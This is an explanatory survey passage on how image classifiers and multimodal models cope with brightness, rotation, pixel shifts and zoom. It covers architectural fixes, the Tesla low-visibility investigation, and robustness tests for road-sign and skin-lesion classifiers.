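Adding brightness to the first three changes lowers the standard classifier's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, a loss of 23% of the pictures it still classified correctly under those three. Adding contrast then removes 18% of the remainder. The series never tests rotation and brightness together without the other changes, so it cannot show whether the two reinforce each other or cause separate errors.

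The figures for rotation probably overstate robustness. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps are hardly better than a random guess at finding angles that cause errors, and a grid search would probably have found more errors here too. Gradient steps should work better for brightness, because pixel values change smoothly with b until they clip.

Combined training raises accuracy under the five semantic transformations from 21.1% to 38.9%. It also lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, but most of this loss comes from the noise training, since a network trained only against noise has a clean accuracy of 62.4%. That network's accuracy under the same five transformations is only 9.0%, less than half the standard classifier's. Hsiung and colleagues ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard under their own attack and found little correlation with the ranking under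 norm-bounded attack.

The permitted range of changes matters at least as much as the number of changes. Li and colleagues' attacker changed only brightness, by up to 40%, and did about as much damage to a similar classifier as all five changes did here. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so these percentages do not measure a current model's accuracy in changing light.

### Uniform shifts and real light

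A pure brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, which real changes in light rarely do. The closest physical match is faint stray light spread evenly inside the lens. Dimming a lamp multiplies the light by a factor, so a contrast factor describes it better. With the usual encoding of image files, halving the light multiplies the stored values by roughly 0.73.

Cameras compensate for much of the change in lighting by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal. A photograph taken at night can therefore be about as bright on average as one taken during the day, but with more noise, more motion blur and clipped patches around headlights. Darkening a daytime photograph by a fixed amount reproduces none of these effects.

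Shadow and glare are local. A shadow darkens one region, leaves the rest alone and adds an edge that a classifier may mistake for the outline of an object. Glare clips one patch completely and spreads a weaker veil around it. Fog depends on distance. In the standard model,

x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · A

where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the fraction of light that gets through it. This is a change of contrast and brightness with c = t and b = (1 − t) · A, but t shrinks with distance. If half the light gets through 50 metres of fog, a quarter gets through 100 metres. One pair of settings can describe a road sign that fills the picture, because the whole sign is about equally far away, but not a street.

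Real and artificial brightness changes also clip values at different points. A real camera clips when it records the scene, before any software processes the values. Artificially darkening an overexposed photograph turns its white areas grey, whereas less light on the real scene would have let the camera record the missing detail. Artificially brightening a well-exposed photograph destroys detail that automatic exposure might have kept.

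Fazlija and colleagues' colour experiments give a rough idea of how much a search limited to uniform changes can miss. On the same network and photographs, an attack that recoloured separate regions with realistic colours succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a uniform shift. The gap could be much smaller for natural light, which isn't optimised to cause errors as the attack's colours were. Still, passing a test of uniform shifts is weak evidence of robustness to local changes.

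### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads show the danger of poor camera visibility. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the use of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, in reduced visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the investigation began after a Model Y with the software engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, and the original case also included three other incidents.

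The investigation concerns a whole driving system, not just an image classifier. The software detects and tracks other road users, plans a path and controls the car, and the driver has to supervise it. A failure in any of these steps can cause a crash, and nothing published about the case traces a crash to a single misclassified image.

By March 2026, NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The case involves 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) reports that the regulator had linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more.

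The conditions were sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which affect some parts of a picture more than others. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A separate function is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility has become poor and alert the driver, but it gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the crash. Tesla has since updated this function, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

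This second failure also matters for testing classifiers. Once glare has clipped the relevant part of a picture, the label can no longer be recovered from the pixels, so the correct output is a warning. Worst-case accuracy does not count a warning as correct. A test for a safety-critical camera also has to measure how reliably and how early the system detects that a picture has become unusable.

Another sensor could supply information missing from the camera image. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. Jalopnik objects that glare and fog barely affect radar. NHTSA is now examining that decision too. On 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report from the news site Electrek. One is for everything connected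 with an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. In late July, the engineering analysis was still open.

The nine incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which would require the distance driven in glare, fog and dust, and a complete count of crashes. NHTSA doubts its count is complete because of gaps in Tesla's data.

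## One-pixel shifts, zoom and rotated photographs in large current models

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained on at most the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. Developers have since trained models on billions of images, and some researchers expected the extra data to make models tolerate small shifts and rotations without any special design. Scale has made these failures rarer but hasn't removed them. The evidence is good for one-pixel shifts in models from about 2023 and for small objects in models from 2026, but there is little evidence on how often the newest models mislabel a tilted photograph.

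### A shift of one pixel, as from a moving camera

When a camera turns very slightly, a column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new one enters on the other. *Lost in Translation*, by Shifman and Weiss, imitates this by resizing each ImageNet photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting a 224 by 224 square from it, and then moving the square by one pixel. The two crops share all their pixels except at the edges, so interpolation and black borders can't explain a changed label. Shifman and Weiss also chose photographs whose object lies inside every possible crop.

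They report two measures. Consistency, the average-case measure, is the probability that a random permitted shift leaves the classifier's label unchanged. Adversarial robustness, the worst-case measure, is the share of photographs whose label stays the same under every permitted shift. Like Fawzi and Frossard's score, both compare the new label with the classifier's original label rather than the correct one.

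The table turns their figures round and gives the share of photographs whose label changes.

| Model | Accuracy | Random 1-pixel shift | Worst 1-pixel shift | Worst shift of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

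ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. Open-CLIP was trained on 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on a large unlabeled collection. AFC is a network designed to withstand shifts.

Training on more data did not by itself make models more stable. Open-CLIP is about as unstable as the much older ResNet-50, and DINOv2 is no more stable than ConvNeXt-L. The comparison is a little unfair to open-CLIP, because Shifman and Weiss labelled its images by looking up similar ones, whereas the other models in the table had a trained final layer.

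Their best-known figure, that a one-pixel shift matters for about 40% of images, describes the representation (the list of numbers a network computes before it chooses a label) and is not an error rate. They used this list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. The worst one-pixel shift changed the closest match for 37.6% of photographs with DINOv2 and 43.0% with open-CLIP. In a class such as golf balls, many of the 1,300 pictures are nearly equally similar, so a slight change in the numbers can change which one is closest. That matters for image search, but DINOv2's label changed for only 6.6% of the photographs.

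DINOv2's confidence in the correct label rises and falls repeatedly as the crop slides sideways. Shifman and Weiss attribute this to the model's vision transformer architecture, which divides an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

### Can a model tell how a photograph is turned?

Many of the largest current models are multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked such models how far a photograph had been turned counterclockwise, choosing from 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They filtered 350 photographs by hand to remove those that look much the same when turned, such as a table seen from above. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 50-photograph part of the benchmark, which they also gave to people.

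| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The models recognise an upright photograph and usually an upside-down one, but they confuse the two sideways positions. GPT-5's average over 90 and 270 degrees is exactly 50%, the score expected from recognising that a photograph is sideways and then guessing which way. When Niu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs, its accuracy at 180 degrees rose to about 80%, but any gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270, and vice versa.

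A model can score poorly on RotBench and still label rotated photographs correctly, because the test measures whether it can identify the angle k, whereas a classifier should return the same label y at every angle. A perfectly invariant classifier would give the same answer for all four versions of a photograph and score 25%. Knowing the angle is useful for other purposes, such as guiding a robot arm with a moving camera. Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether six small open models could predict what a piece of text would read after a half turn, and the best score under any of five wordings was 2.9%.

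Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed six models a picture and a second one turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They asked the models to name the object from a list of seven and to say whether the second picture could be a rotation of the first. All six named every object in the photographs correctly. On the rotation question, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B was right 50% of the time because it almost always said no, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% and GPT-5.2 scored 99.5%.

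The perfect naming scores are weak evidence of robustness to rotation, because the upright picture always appeared beside the rotated one and a model could take the answer from it. Choosing among seven options is also far easier than choosing among ImageNet's thousand. The test doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 mislabels a photograph that it sees only rotated.

For CLIP-type models, which match pictures with captions, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports 57.4% accuracy on rotated pictures for a large model and 30.1% for a small one. Size and training data clearly help. But the large model averages only 56.8% over the whole benchmark, so much of its error on rotated pictures probably has little to do with rotation.

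### Apparent size and zoom

Large models have a simpler difficulty with small objects, because they receive a picture as a limited number of tokens, each covering a small square patch. The service that runs the model often shrinks a large picture to fit. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express an object's apparent size as

S = m · s / t

where m is the object's side in pixels in the original picture, s is the factor by which the picture shrinks and t is the side of a token in pixels. One of their architectural drawings is 11,236 pixels wide and 7,698 high, with symbols 74 pixels across. Fitting it into 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels shrinks it by a factor of 0.17. Each symbol is then about 13 pixels across, so S is 0.4, less than half a token.

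They asked 12 models to find every copy of a given symbol, in about 187,000 requests. The share of copies found rises gradually with S, and the S at which a model finds half of them ranges from below 0.3 to 1.28. Newer models need a lower S. To reach 90% on both the share of copies found and the share of answers that were right, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29 with the same number of tokens.

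Cutting 34 drawings into overlapping pieces instead of sending them whole, with each piece at the same scale as the whole drawing or larger, raised the share of symbols found from 62% to 90% for Gemini 3.8, from 83% to 92% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 85% to 98% for Gemini 4 and from 97% to 100% for GPT-6.1. The gains for Claude and GPT-6.1 could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 had little room to improve on these drawings, but the limit remains, because doubling S across a whole picture takes four times as many tokens.

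Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, separated the effect of shrinking a picture from the model's ability to read small text by printing random five-character codes on plain grey pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels high in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, but the letters had to be 12.0 pixels high in one 8,000 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu then applied an older, stricter limit that leaves Claude 1.74 times fewer pixels per side. If shrinking were the only cause, the letters would have to be 1.74 times as high under this limit. On the largest pictures, the measured ratios were 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet.

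Shrinking explains only part of the loss on real photographs. Vohra and Xu asked the models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects and found that cutting each photograph into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Claude had received about half of the photographs at full size, and on those, tiling still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu believe tiling helps because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

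Among the questions that a model got right only with tiles, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer without tiles in 43% to 48% of cases, and the two Claude models did so in 5% to 9%.

Classification tests show a pattern similar to that in the symbol-finding and question-answering tests. *Concept Regions Matter* found that reduced scale was the hardest change for CLIP-type models and made them rely more on the background. In *CIVET* (2025), shrinking objects to a quarter of their size lowered most models' accuracy at naming properties and positions. Models cope with size changes much better when the characters are familiar. Qiu and colleagues shrank a character to between 90% and 10% of its size and asked models whether it matched the full-size original. For printed English letters, every model was right more than 98% of the time. For characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare,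 GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 98.8% when the sizes were equal to 79.7% when they differed.

A tolerance for zoom therefore needs to include a minimum object size, in pixels or tokens, as well as a zoom factor. Shrinking a stop sign to a quarter of its width is harmless if the sign was 400 pixels wide, but a sign that was 20 pixels wide shrinks to 5 and may become unrecognizable.

### Filtering before downsampling

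If scale alone doesn't secure invariance, a designer can try to build it in. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so its output moves along with the picture. Most convolutional networks also downsample, for example by keeping only every second value, and this is where the property breaks. Take a row of values

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Keeping the first, third and fifth values of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0. If the stripes first shift by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1. The fine stripes become a uniform area whose brightness depends on the shift, an effect known as aliasing.

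A low-pass filter fixes this by blurring away any pattern too fine for the coarser grid before the network discards values. Replacing each value with a quarter of its left neighbour plus half of itself plus a quarter of its right neighbour turns the whole row into 0.5s, so the shift no longer matters. This removes the stripes, which the coarser grid couldn't have shown anyway.

Such a simple blur is not exact on less regular pictures. It leaves some fine detail, and the network's next step, which typically sets negative values to zero, creates more. AFC replaces that step with a polynomial, which produces only a limited amount of fine detail that filtering can remove. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) instead compares the values at odd places with those at even places and always keeps the set with larger values, so it keeps the same set whichever way the picture shifts.

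These designs are exact only for cyclic shifts, in which a pixel column that leaves on the right comes back on the left. APS also needs whole-pixel shifts, because a half-pixel shift replaces both sets with interpolated values. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares three versions of a small transformer under cyclic shifts. In the last two columns, the attacker picks the worst shift from a grid.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
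|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| APS | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The gain is large, and the alias-free version achieves it without losing clean accuracy. AFC never changes its label under a whole-pixel cyclic shift, but cameras do not produce cyclic shifts. In Shifman and Weiss's test, where new pixels enter at the edge, the worst one-pixel shift changed 2.7% of AFC's labels, and the worst shift of up to nine pixels changed 12.3%. That is still the best result among the five networks in the first table above.

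Making a network robust to shifts does not make it robust to rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests how well a simple program can mark out objects from a network's internal features, with a score of 1 meaning that the marked areas match the true ones perfectly. A modified DINOv2 that handles cyclic shifts almost exactly scored 0.769 with or without such a shift. After a quarter turn, the modified model scored 0.445 and ordinary DINOv2 scored 0.456.

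### Four rotations built into the filters

In ordinary convolution, the features shift when the image shifts. Group-equivariant convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, extends this property to rotations. A network is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a known way, and a final step can then remove that change to make the network invariant. In the simplest version, the network applies each filter in four orientations.

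Take a patch of two by two pixels with a bright left column, and a filter that looks for exactly that:

patch = (1, 0 / 1, 0), filter = (1, −1 / 1, −1)

where the slash separates the upper row from the lower. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 2. With the filter turned counterclockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the sums are 0, −2 and 0, so the four responses are

2, 0, −2, 0.

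Now turn the patch itself by 90 degrees, which puts the bright pixels in the lower row. The responses become

0, 2, 0, −2.

They are the same four numbers, shifted by one place. Later layers preserve this order, and the last layer takes the maximum or average over the four orientations, so its output does not depend on the order.

The guarantee is exact for quarter turns, because they map a square grid of pixels onto itself without interpolation, but some kinds of downsampling can still break it. If a picture has eight rows and eight columns, each numbered 0 to 7, and the network keeps only the even-numbered ones, a quarter turn moves columns 0, 2, 4 and 6 to rows 7, 5, 3 and 1, which the network discards. Using nine rows and columns, or averaging over two-by-two blocks, avoids the problem.

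The guarantee does not cover a rotation by 10 degrees. Designers can add more orientations, but they then have to interpolate the turned filters, which makes the result only approximate. The frame also cuts off the corners, so a square photograph turned by 45 degrees loses 17% of its area. The four orientations still reduce the problem, because every angle lies within 45 degrees of a quarter turn and the network only has to learn that remaining range from examples. But they also make it impossible for the network to tell a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape upside down.

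Any existing classifier can gain the same exact invariance by averaging its scores over all four rotated copies of a picture, because rotating the picture only reorders the copies. This takes four times the computation. Niu and colleagues used a similar method for RotBench. They rotated each photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o for the angle each time, subtracted the added rotation and took the majority answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on photographs rotated by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. The method relies on knowing that only four angles can occur.

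A change of coordinates does something similar for rotation by any angle combined with zoom. If the network represents each point by its direction from the centre, φ, and the logarithm of its distance, ln r, then rotating the picture by θ adds θ to every φ, and enlarging it by a factor s adds ln s to every ln r. Both become shifts, and a convolution's output shifts with its input. Rotation causes no border problem because φ wraps around, but zooming pushes content over the outer edge. The method also depends on the object being at the centre.

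### Choosing a standard crop or pose

The remaining approach standardises the picture first and leaves the classifier unchanged. For shifts, Shifman and Weiss score every 140 by 140 crop of a 224 by 224 picture with a fixed formula and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. The formula needn't recognise anything, and even a random filter works. As long as the shifted picture still contains that crop and no higher-scoring one has entered, the classifier receives identical pixels and must return the same label.

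If the winner is equally likely to lie anywhere, the share of pictures whose label an attacker can change with shifts of up to Δ pixels is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

where n is the width of the picture and k that of the crop. For one pixel this is 1 − (83/87)², or 9.0%. The real figure is much lower because the classifier often gives two different crops the same label. With DINOv2 and the random filter, the worst one-pixel shift changed 1.3% of labels instead of 6.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. For shifts of up to nine pixels the bound rises to 58%, though the measured share was only 10%. The method covers whole-pixel shifts only, since interpolation after a half-pixel shift would alter every crop.

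Undoing rotation and zoom requires an estimate of the pose. A spatial transformer is a small network that estimates how a picture has been turned, scaled or slanted and reverses the change before classification. If turning a picture by θ always raised the estimated angle by exactly θ, the classifier would receive the same standard picture every time, apart from interpolation blur and lost corners. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, acknowledge that a learned estimate isn't guaranteed to follow the rotation this exactly. Their spatial transformer limits each estimate to a set range, so that a bad estimate can't, for instance, squash the picture into a line.

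They tested it on photographs of moths, which can lie at any angle, after rotating, shrinking and slanting the pictures. On a European collection with 200 classes, a standard transformer was right 90.2% of the time, and one trained on randomly transformed copies was right 95.1% of the time. The better of two versions of their method reached 96.5%, and a spatial transformer that estimates the pose in the logarithmic coordinates described above reached 93.8%. All the spatial transformers were also trained on transformed copies, so most of the improvement came from the training data and 1.4 points came from standardising the pose.

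The benefit is larger when the classifier can't be retrained on rotated pictures. One classifier of handwritten digits was 98.9% accurate on upright digits but 53.0% accurate on rotated ones. Putting the pose network in front of it, without changing the classifier, raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.1% and lowered accuracy on upright digits by about two points. The pose network corrected most of the errors, but it also changed up to 9% of the correct answers for a given digit to wrong ones.

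On breast ultrasound, Schmidt and colleagues' correction lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 84.7% at best. They suspect this is because the training set was small (546 images) and because one side of an ultrasound image always faces the probe. Orientation therefore carries information in these images, and an unnecessary correction can only add noise.

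## Which transformations count for road signs and for skin lesions

Road signs, like breast ultrasounds, have a right way up. In Germany, a white arrow pointing up on a blue disc means "go straight on", but rotating the sign 90 degrees clockwise changes its meaning to "turn right". Mirroring changes "keep left" to "keep right". Skin lesions and tissue samples on microscope slides have no right way up, since a doctor can photograph a mole from any side and a sample can lie at any angle. A skin-lesion classifier should therefore give the same result at every angle, but a road-sign classifier that did so would confuse signs with different meanings and send cars the wrong way.

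### Where the tolerance has to stop

Suppose that turning one sign by an angle α produces another sign with a different meaning, and that a classifier has to tolerate rotations of up to τ either way. Turning the first sign by α/2 towards the second gives the same picture as turning the second by α/2 towards the first. If τ is α/2 or more, this picture needs both labels, which no classifier can give. So

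τ < α/2

and for the arrows, where α is 90 degrees, the tolerance has to stay below 45. The angles that occur on the road are much smaller. A sloping road, a bent pole and a crooked camera mount will usually add up to a few degrees.

Mirroring has no small version, so a tolerance either includes it or excludes it. When a sign such as "keep left" is mirrored, its label should change to "keep right". Developers can add mirrored pictures to the training data as long as they swap these labels too. Many training programs mirror pictures at random without changing the labels. This is harmless for pictures of cats or moles, but it teaches a road-sign classifier to ignore the difference between left and right.

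The two tasks differ in other ways as well.

| Change | Road signs | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | A few degrees; a quarter turn can change the meaning | Every angle |
| Mirroring | Can change the meaning | Harmless |
| Apparent size | Grows several times over as the car approaches | Varies with the camera, but real size is a clue to melanoma |
| Brightness | Direct sun, dusk, shadow, headlights | Lamp and exposure |
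| Colour | Varies with the light and with fading paint | Small shifts between cameras; a large shift can change the diagnosis |
| Covering | Dirt, snow, stickers | Hair, ink marks, air bubbles |

Doctors look for blue-white areas in a skin lesion because they are a warning sign of melanoma. The recolouring attack of Hosseini and Poovendran can move an image's hue halfway round the colour wheel, which turns a brown pixel (red 0.6, green 0.4, blue 0.2) greyish blue (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). A horse is still recognisable after this change, but a mole that has turned from brown to blue may need a biopsy.

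Rotation carries some risk for lesions too, because interpolation blur can hide faint structures. Quarter turns and mirror images avoid this blur, and together they give eight versions of a square picture, all equally sharp and with the same diagnosis.

### Classifiers that ignore too much

Robustness research mostly looks for classifiers that react to changes they should ignore. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which a classifier ignores a change that matters. If h(x) is the label that people give to a picture, the attacker looks for an altered picture x* with

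f(x*) = f(x), h(x*) ≠ h(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

so people change their answer and the classifier doesn't. People must also still see a valid object, and not just a smudge.

They built such pictures from MNIST digits. For each digit, a program found the closest training picture of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic pictures and 88% of the hand-made ones.

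The most telling result comes from a classifier with a proven certified accuracy of 87% for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic pictures, it returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited pictures, it matched their labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was mathematically correct, but the norm ball around a 3 also contained pictures of a 5, and for those pictures the certificate guaranteed a wrong answer. Certified accuracy is useful only if the correct label stays the same throughout the tolerance.

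Ordinary testing didn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are so tidy that the test set contains no such borderline pictures. Whether testing would reveal a similar fault elsewhere depends on the task. A road-sign classifier that ignored rotation would confuse "keep left" with "keep right", whose arrows are a quarter turn apart, and any test set with both signs would show it. Testing might not reveal that a skin-lesion classifier had learned to ignore blue if most of the blue-white lesions in the test set were also irregular in shape.

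Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers on digits that were rotated and shifted as well as noisy. These classifiers agreed with people more often than those trained on noise alone, but less often than a classifier with no defence at all. There is probably no general formula for a safe tolerance. A measure of distance that always placed pictures with the same meaning closer together than pictures with different meanings would solve the classification problem, since any new picture could be given the label of its nearest neighbour. People therefore have to set the limits for each task, if necessary by running experiments on what people can still recognise.

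### Tests of traffic-sign classifiers

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and outside co-authors, gives a practical example of choosing transformations for road signs. The team trained two networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training pictures and 12,630 test pictures in 43 classes. The first network was pretrained on ImageNet, took pictures 299 pixels wide and reached 99.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The second was smaller, was trained from scratch on pictures 32 pixels wide and reached 97.4%.

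Both networks trained on randomly altered copies of images, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops down to 60% of the side length and small changes of colour. One copy in ten was converted to greyscale. Removing colour is reasonable for signs, which drivers can mostly tell apart by shape and symbol, but it would be a strange choice for moles, because doctors use colour to diagnose them.

The researchers based the test changes on conditions on the road and on faults in cameras and software. They included mirroring only for signs whose class it doesn't change. Their robustness score is the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under every change they tried, so multiplying it by clean accuracy gives worst-case accuracy. Both networks scored at least 93.9% under rotation, random noise and uniform changes of brightness or hue. The smaller network's worst-case accuracy was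 therefore at least 91.5% under these changes.

The scores fell as the tests became more realistic. A uniform brightness change did little damage, but both networks became much more fragile when some parts of the picture could brighten while others darkened, as happens when sunlight falls on a shiny sign. Stickers, which are common on city signs, did even more harm. Berghoff and colleagues placed a single sticker of varying size, position and angle on each sign and report that robustness was very low. Pictures taken in direct sunlight or near-darkness stood out among the failures.

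Combined changes were also worse than single ones. The score was 94.7% for shifts alone, 93.0% for scaling alone and 85.5% for both together. At most 12.3% of the pictures (5.3% plus 7.0%) failed under shifts alone or scaling alone, but 14.5% failed under the combination, so at least 2.2% failed only when shift and scaling occurred together.

The networks did far worse against small changes to individual pixels. The smaller network withstood them on about half of the pictures and the larger one on almost none, although the larger one made less than half as many errors on unaltered signs. Ranking the two networks by resistance to pixel noise would therefore have favored the one that was less accurate on unaltered signs.

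The networks are now old and took little compute to train. Berghoff and colleagues expected carmakers' own networks to be more robust on average. The study's lasting value is its procedure, which uses the results of the first tests to choose further ones. Both networks would have passed if testing had stopped at uniform brightness changes.

### Photographs of the same mole

Berghoff and colleagues contrast traffic signs with medical pictures, which hospitals can take under much more standardised conditions. Tests on skin lesions suggest that this standardisation doesn't go far enough. For *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, published in March 2021, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues trained three common network designs to tell melanoma from nevus, an ordinary mole, in dermoscopic pictures, which doctors take through a special magnifying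 lens.

The study used two test sets, each with several pictures of every lesion. In one set, software produced the variants by rotation, zoom and similar changes. In the other, the variants were separate photographs of the same lesion. On both sets, all three designs changed their answers between pictures of the same lesion. The second set is more convincing evidence because its variants were not simulated. Two photographs of one mole could get different diagnoses even when a person would find them hard to tell apart.

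Maron and colleagues then tried three fixes: more data augmentation, anti-aliasing filters, and test-time augmentation, which averages a network's outputs over several altered copies of an image. All three made the network's answers more stable without reducing performance, but the improvement was clear only on the artificial set and minor on the real photographs. Two photographs can differ in focus, lighting, pressure on the skin and viewing angle at once, and training on rotated and enlarged copies covers little of this variation.

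*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021) reports tests of melanoma classifiers under rotation, mirroring and changes of brightness and contrast. For one classifier, the median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014. Yet on one set of 101 lesions, its decision depended on the alteration for 16 of them. Most alterations had little effect, but a lesion counts as unstable if any one of them pushes its probability across the threshold for treatment. Across all the test sets, simple alterations led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

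Test-time augmentation didn't help that classifier separate melanomas from harmless lesions. This is compatible with the more stable answers that Maron and colleagues found, because averaging can make the answers for one lesion more consistent even when the diagnosis is wrong. The method remains in use. *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification*, from 2024, averages over 24 versions of each picture, which takes 24 times as much computation.

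In September 2021, Maron, Schlager and colleagues followed with *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, a public test of 319 biopsy-confirmed lesions, 194 of them melanomas. One set of altered images tests robustness to poor image quality, and another tests stability under small changes. The researchers withhold the correct labels and score other people's results themselves, so that nobody can train on the answers. All four networks they tried were susceptible to both kinds of change.

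Some changes have no formula, such as the change from dermoscopic pictures to the ordinary close-up photographs that many clinics have to use because they don't own a dermoscopic lens. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, therefore used real pictures of 350 lesions, each photographed both ways, to test a commercial classifier trained on 129,487 dermoscopic pictures.

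There is little evidence that correcting the angle of skin lesion images before classification helps much, though the idea is appealing because every angle counts for lesions. In the medical experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, the better version of their method raised accuracy on skin lesions from 76.6% to 77.7%, and on slides of bowel tissue from 91.4% to 91.8%. The largest gain, from 88.1% to 93.2%, was on chest X-rays, which are nearly always upright and so need almost no correction. They also found that the method often predicted nearly the same correction for every picture, so something other than a better angle probably explains much of the improvement.

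### How engineers list the relevant changes

For a camera on a car, the list of possible changes is long, and a tester's imagination is an unreliable guide to it. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a systematic way to draw it up. They begin with causes, which they take from an earlier catalogue of thirty and sort into five groups:

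- differences between one camera and the next, such as a misaligned lens
- ageing, such as a mount that vibration has loosened
- use, such as scratches and dirt
- the environment, such as low light or extreme heat
- interference from the rest of the car, such as distortion by the windscreen

Engineers check whether each cause alters the brightness or colour of pixels, their position, or both. They remove causes that only delay or drop whole frames, because these don't change the images themselves. This leaves 22 causes, each of which is given two or three possible states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for a scratched lens.

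The next step, situation coverage, is to list every combination of states within a group. The group for use has six causes, four with two states and two with three, which makes 144 combinations. Removing those that are impossible or contradictory leaves 108. The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, 252 in all. Each combination is entered as a line in a table and becomes a requirement, such as that the system must recognise pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away under exactly those conditions.

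Such a table shows which combinations are untested. For example, the line for a scratched lens together with a displaced camera is empty if nobody has tested that pair. But the table leaves out combinations across groups, such as an old lens and low sun, which a car may well encounter together. Multiplying the five numbers gives about 80.6 million lines, far too many to test. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the selection of the most critical ones to future work.

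The method also gives little detail about how large a change the system must tolerate. "Misaligned" might mean half a degree or five. For scratches, the paper defines "low" as tolerable for the AI system and "high" as bad enough to impair it, which makes the requirement circular because the system only has to work under conditions where it already works. An engineer would have to replace these words with measured quantities before anyone could test the requirement. The paper is a proposal illustrated with invented expert judgements, and it reports no trial on a real camera.

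### From altered pictures to failed drives

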